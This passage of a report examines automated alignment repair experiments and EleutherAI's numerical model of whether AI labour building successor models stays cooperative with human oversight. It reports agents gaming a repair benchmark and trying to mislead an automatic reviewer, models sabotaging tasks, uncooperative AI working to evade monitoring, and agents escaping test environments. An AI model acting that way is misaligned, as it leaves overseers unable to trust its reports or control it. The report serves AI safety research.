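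The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on another test that the agents didn't know about. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up when tested with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations. Optimising for just one test did not produce a general improvement. The repairs also fell far short of removing every fault. In Chen and colleagues' sycophancy comparisons, the full set-up closed less than a third of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

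For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. Each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

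In an experiment that comes closer to a lineage, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The successful attempt used only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 had been choosing its methods by their scores on this same kind of audit, which probably inflated the 65%, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

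A repair process can also introduce faults. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiments, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated a test's format in the training data or tried to mislead the automatic reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the agents' code and confirmed suspected cheating afterwards, so 2.4% may be an underestimate because of shared blind spots.

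All this concerns failures that people had already defined and learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that much alignment research has no clear test of success. Even without sabotage, an AI system could produce a convincing safety case for its successor that contains errors neither it nor its overseers notice. This would be worse than failing to find a solution, because the developers would wrongly believe they had one.

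In the toy model's terms, Chen and colleagues have shown that r can be well above zero for visible defects when the repairer is a released, reasonably well-aligned model. They repaired each model only once, didn't use a repaired model to repair the next one, and didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also didn't compare repairers with different levels of misalignment, so the factor 1 − m, which creates the tipping point, is untested. An experimenter could test it by giving the same faulty model to several repairers with known, deliberately introduced defects, and then having each repaired model repair the next for several generations. If the defective repairers did worse, the lineage would have a tipping point. They might do nearly as well, because in this set-up people choose the tests and a separate program does the scoring. Repair would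 then continue at a roughly constant rate even in a lineage that had begun to become misaligned, but only for the faults that the tests can detect.

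## A numerical model of an AI workforce that builds its successors

The toy model of corrigibility tracks a single quantity and uses invented numbers. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a fuller model on its blog and estimated the parameters from public data. David Johnston, who wrote most of the post, wanted to know whether the AI labour that builds each new generation will stay mostly cooperative with human oversight. He hopes a better version could give early warning of a loss of control.

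### Two pools of labour

The model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Behaviour is uncooperative if a mature later audit of the same AI model would flag it and it also tends to instil itself in successors. Cooperative behaviour has to pass itself on too. The division applies to tasks, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks supplies 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool.

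Let c and u be the two pools' shares of AI labour, with c + u = 1, and let h be human labour per unit of AI labour. Human labour stays fixed while AI labour grows, so h shrinks towards zero. Four more quantities determine what the workforce produces.

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| k | Leakage: the share of well-behaved development work that unintentionally produces uncooperative labour | 6.2% |
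| w | Relative self-propagation: how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, compared with cooperative labour | 1 |
| O | The share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed | 28% at the start |
| δ | The share of caught work that they discard instead of redirecting | 70% |

Human and AI labour can leak at different rates in the full model, but the central case gives them the same rate. The uncooperative labour that would appear if nobody caught any of it is

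G = k(c + h) + wu.

The first term is leakage from cooperative AI systems and people, and the second is the uncooperative pool reproducing itself. Fixes catch a fraction O of both, which leaves

new uncooperative labour = (1 − O)G

new cooperative labour = (1 − k)(c + h) + (1 − δ)OG.

The last term is caught work that developers put to good use. An output filter discards bad answers, so δ is close to 1 for filters. Retraining a model to remove a fault leaves a working model, so δ is close to 0 for retraining.

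At the start of the central case, u is 5% and h is 5. G is then about 0.42, of which 0.37 is leakage and 0.05 is self-propagation. After fixes, the workforce adds 0.30 units of uncooperative labour for every 5.6 units of cooperative labour. Uncooperative labour is therefore 5% of the labour added, so its share of the workforce holds steady for the moment.

Each pool's share moves towards its share of new production. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of in years, so a faster takeoff passes through the same states in fewer months.

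### The link to Eigen's condition

The following derivation is this report's own. To simplify, it holds O constant, ignores human labour, and assumes that developers discard everything they catch. The cooperative pool then produces (1 − k)c, and the uncooperative pool gains (1 − O)(kc + wu).

Suppose that cooperative labour has become rare, so that u is close to 1. A unit of cooperative labour still produces 1 − k units of its own kind, while the average unit of labour produces about (1 − O)w. The cooperative share therefore recovers only if

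1 − k > (1 − O)w.

This condition is Eigen's σQ > 1, with Q = 1 − k and σ = 1/((1 − O)w). Cooperative labour corresponds to the master sequence, and leakage to the copying error. Finding and fixing misbehaviour acts as selection because it lowers the output of the competing pool without reducing leakage from cooperative labour.

With 5% leakage and equal propagation, O has to exceed 5%. If uncooperative labour propagates 1.5 times as well, O has to exceed 1 − 0.95/1.5, or about 37%. When the condition holds, the uncooperative share settles at

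(1 − O)k / (1 − Ok − (1 − O)w).

The result differs slightly from Eigen's formula for the master sequence's share because fixes also catch some of the leaked work before it joins the other pool.

Now suppose developers redirect everything they catch. Even if all labour were uncooperative, a fraction O of what it produced would become cooperative, so the cooperative share can't fall to zero as long as O stays above zero. Redirection acts like back mutation in Eigen's model, which also removes the strict threshold. The table gives the long-run uncooperative share with 5% leakage.

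| Found and fixed, O | Discarded, w = 1 | Discarded, w = 1.5 | Redirected, w = 1 | Redirected, w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 95% |
| 10% | 47% | 100% | 31% | 73% |
| 25% | 16% | 100% | 13% | 38% |
| 40% | 8% | 38% | 7% | 15% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% | 5% | 8% |

Even without the sharp limit, most labour can still end up uncooperative in the upper rows. If the pools propagate equally well, what developers do with the caught work hardly matters once they catch half of all misbehaviour.

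### How the limit comes back

In EleutherAI's full model, O varies. Cooperative labour and people build up monitoring, but misbehaviour becomes harder to see as AI development grows and becomes more complicated, and as uncooperative labour works on evasion. The central case assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour produces twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring. Developers also need time to fix what they find, so only about 56% of the known problems are fixed at any time.

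Once human labour has become negligible, these assumptions give roughly

O ≈ 0.56c / (c + 1 + 2u),

where the 1 stands for growing complexity and 2u for evasion. With no uncooperative labour, O is 28%. It falls to 19% when a quarter of the labour is uncooperative, to 11% at a half, and to zero when there is no cooperative labour left to do the monitoring.

Redirection no longer guarantees survival, because it depends on monitoring. If nearly all labour is uncooperative, a unit of cooperative labour reproduces 0.938 units directly, and its monitoring converts about 0.056 more. The total of 0.994 is less than the 1 unit that a unit of uncooperative labour produces, so the cooperative pool shrinks.

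Solving the equations for AI labour alone gives a stable state at about 25% uncooperative and a tipping point at about 93%. The central case therefore has two basins of attraction, much like the toy model of corrigibility. If leakage is about 8% instead of 6.2%, the stable state and the tipping point merge and disappear, and the uncooperative pool takes over from any starting point. EleutherAI's range for leakage from human labour is 6.2% to 8.3%, so the central case is close to the point where the stable state disappears.

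Johnston warns against relying on the model in this region. The model doesn't account for an uncooperative pool large enough to attack the cooperative one openly, or alarming enough for companies to divert resources from building AI to controlling it. He counts any uncooperative share above 10% as high risk and doesn't read much into differences above that level.

### The central forecast and what would change it

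The published central case settles at about 25%, which agrees with the calculation above. This is a useful check because AI systems did most of the post's derivations and programming.

The share starts at 5%, when people do most of the work and nearly all uncooperative labour comes from leakage. It rises because, as AI labour grows, uncooperative labour increasingly comes from earlier uncooperative labour, and this effect compounds. Without this self-propagation, the share would never get much above 5%.

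In the central case, AI labour matches human labour after about a year. Uncooperative labour passes 10% roughly 1.4 years after that point and 20% more than five years after it. Among sampled futures that ended above 20%, the median time to pass 20% was about 1.4 years from the same point.

EleutherAI also worked out how far a single parameter would have to move to keep the long-run share below 10%.

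| Quantity | Central value | Needed to stay below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI labour | 6.2% | About half as much |
| Relative self-propagation | 1 | Below 0.7 |
| Monitoring, relative to AI development | 1× | About 3× |
| Speed of fixing known problems | 1× | About 6× |

Faster fixing has limited value because developers can only fix what they have found. Even extremely fast fixing leaves the uncooperative share at about 8%.

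The model moves to the same long-run path whether the initial uncooperative share is high or low, and changing the leakage from human labour makes no lasting difference either. Likewise, the long-run state of the two-state chain depended only on the rates of loss and recovery. The tipping point at 93% doesn't change this in practice, because the model starts with five times as much human labour as AI labour, and people produce mostly cooperative systems whatever the AI systems are like.

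To represent uncertainty, EleutherAI repeatedly drew random values for seven parameters, ran the model on each set, and found that 35% of the runs stayed below 10% in the long run. That figure depends heavily on the ranges chosen. In 18% of the draws, for example, leakage from AI labour was between 22% and 95%, to allow for the possibility that alignment is very hard. The 35% is best read as evidence that the model can produce either outcome, since someone with different views about leakage could get a very different number from the same equations.

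Observed misbehaviour would give developers some warning. Of the runs where they observe no more misbehaviour than today when AI labour matches human labour, 60% end well, compared with 29% of the runs where they observe more and 35% of all runs. Observations are more informative when AI labour is five times human labour, where the shares are 79% with no more misbehaviour than today and 22% with more. But for every sampled run that ended well, another ended badly while its observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's, so a clean record never proves that a lineage is safe.

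Johnston concludes, with many caveats, that developers should invest about three times as much in safety. The model leaves out some of the downside of doing so, because it assumes that corrections are never applied to cooperative labour by mistake.

### Where the numbers come from

The calibration starts with the rate of misbehaviour that developers observe. OpenAI's monitors flagged deception in about 4.8% of production traffic for its o3 model and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. In audits by Google DeepMind, Gemini models sabotaged 2 to 3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but only a fraction of a percent when the scenarios were more natural. EleutherAI settled on a rate of 2.5%.

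The share of misbehaviour that goes unseen is harder to estimate. In artificial tests, monitors caught between 30% and 90% of agents with hidden side tasks, and organisations themselves detect about 43% of intrusions into their computer systems. EleutherAI assumed from these loose comparisons that developers see half of all misbehaviour, which doubles the observed 2.5% to an estimated true rate of 5%.

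The speed of fixing comes from Anthropic's reports on five of its models. Scores for misbehaviour on a fixed audit halved about every four months as new models came out. The calibration assumes that AI labour doubles every five months. The scores measure how severe the misbehaviour is, not how often it occurs. They could also have fallen because developers trained against faults that the audit covers, with less improvement in other faults.

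Nobody measured leakage directly. EleutherAI assumed that today's 5% is stable and solved the production equations for the k that would keep it there. Errors in any of the other estimates therefore affect the 6.2% figure. There was no separate evidence for leakage from AI labour, so the calibration sets it equal to the human rate.

The result depends on how much AI already contributes. The calibration assumes that AI speeds up development by about 20%. EleutherAI reached this figure by discounting what staff at AI companies report, and calls the size of the discount a guess. METR estimates that Anthropic's development speed has roughly doubled in a year, probably mostly because of AI, which suggests that AI labour there could already be close to matching human labour. If AI labour did match human labour and the other starting values were unchanged, the same calculation would give a leakage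 of about 4.5% and a long-run uncooperative share of about 15%. More of today's misbehaviour would then come from self-propagation and less from leakage.

The figure for evasion is also a judgement. Johnston reasons that uncooperative systems would try harder to evade detection because being caught once could end them, but he has no strong reason to choose a twofold advantage over a tenfold one.

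One of the numerical model's predictions, that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same old AI model, has some support from a pattern EleutherAI found in Anthropic's reports. But the newer audits also used different AI judges, which may simply have been stricter. Almost any account in which auditing improves also predicts this pattern, so it is only weak evidence for leakage or self-propagation.

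Repeated audits could still provide better data. If developers keep an old model and the settings in which they used it, they can test it again with each new audit. Once new audits stop finding more misbehavior, the developers have a good estimate of how much the model misbehaved and how much the first audit missed.

### Whether leakage stays constant and misbehaviour spreads

In the central case, leakage stays constant as the systems become more capable. It could rise if they pursue broader goals that conflict more often with the limits people set. For example, a system that has to increase a company's market share has more reasons to cut corners than one that has to score well on a test. Leakage could fall if AI systems are more careful developers than people.

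Johnston explored a large rise by comparing his model with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a system called Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to its developers. He represented this as a leakage of 90%. Developers would then need to make both monitoring and fixing about 30 times as productive to hold uncooperative labour to just over 10%. With leakage that high, they could predict very little from 5% misbehaviour at the start.

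The assumption that all misbehaviour propagates itself matters even more for the 25% forecast. A model that lies to a user about a failed test doesn't necessarily make its successor more likely to lie. EleutherAI acknowledges that misbehaviour today mostly doesn't spread effectively, and treats all of it as self-propagating as a crude allowance for more of it spreading in future. If only a tenth propagates itself, the uncooperative pool settles at about 1.5% of AI labour. The rest of the misbehaviour could still do harm, but it wouldn't build up across generations.

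EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language guide to the model, calls the shift towards misbehaviour that no longer needs human help the most important thing to understand. Experiments have shown that traits can pass between models through training data, but they don't give a value for w. Recent incidents make the assumption more plausible in one respect. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environments passed information down to later agents. Misbehaviour could outlast a single agent this way, but this doesn't show that the agents changed how developers trained the next model.

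Johnston sets w to 1 as a starting assumption rather than measuring it. His reason is that cooperative systems could copy any successful strategy for spreading, but he considers this weak support. He contrasts it with Dan Hendrycks' argument that uncooperative systems will probably spread better.

A constant w also leaves out selection inside the uncooperative pool. In an invented example, half the pool propagates at 0.5 and half at 1.5, so the average is 1. After five rounds without leakage or repair, the better propagators outnumber the others by 243 to 1, and the pool's average is nearly 1.5. A pool whose average looks harmless at first can therefore end up spreading quickly. Johnston suggests dividing each pool into several classes to model this, but every extra class needs parameters that nobody has measured. Temporary bursts would add to the risk. When he let leakage and self-propagation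 fluctuate strongly over time, the share of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 27%.

Lo and Zhao's model suggests that w could also rise over time. As AI systems multiply, limited human help is spread across more of them, so each gains less by being aligned. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and its benefits go to everyone. A low w measured now, while AI systems still depend on people for nearly everything, might therefore not last.
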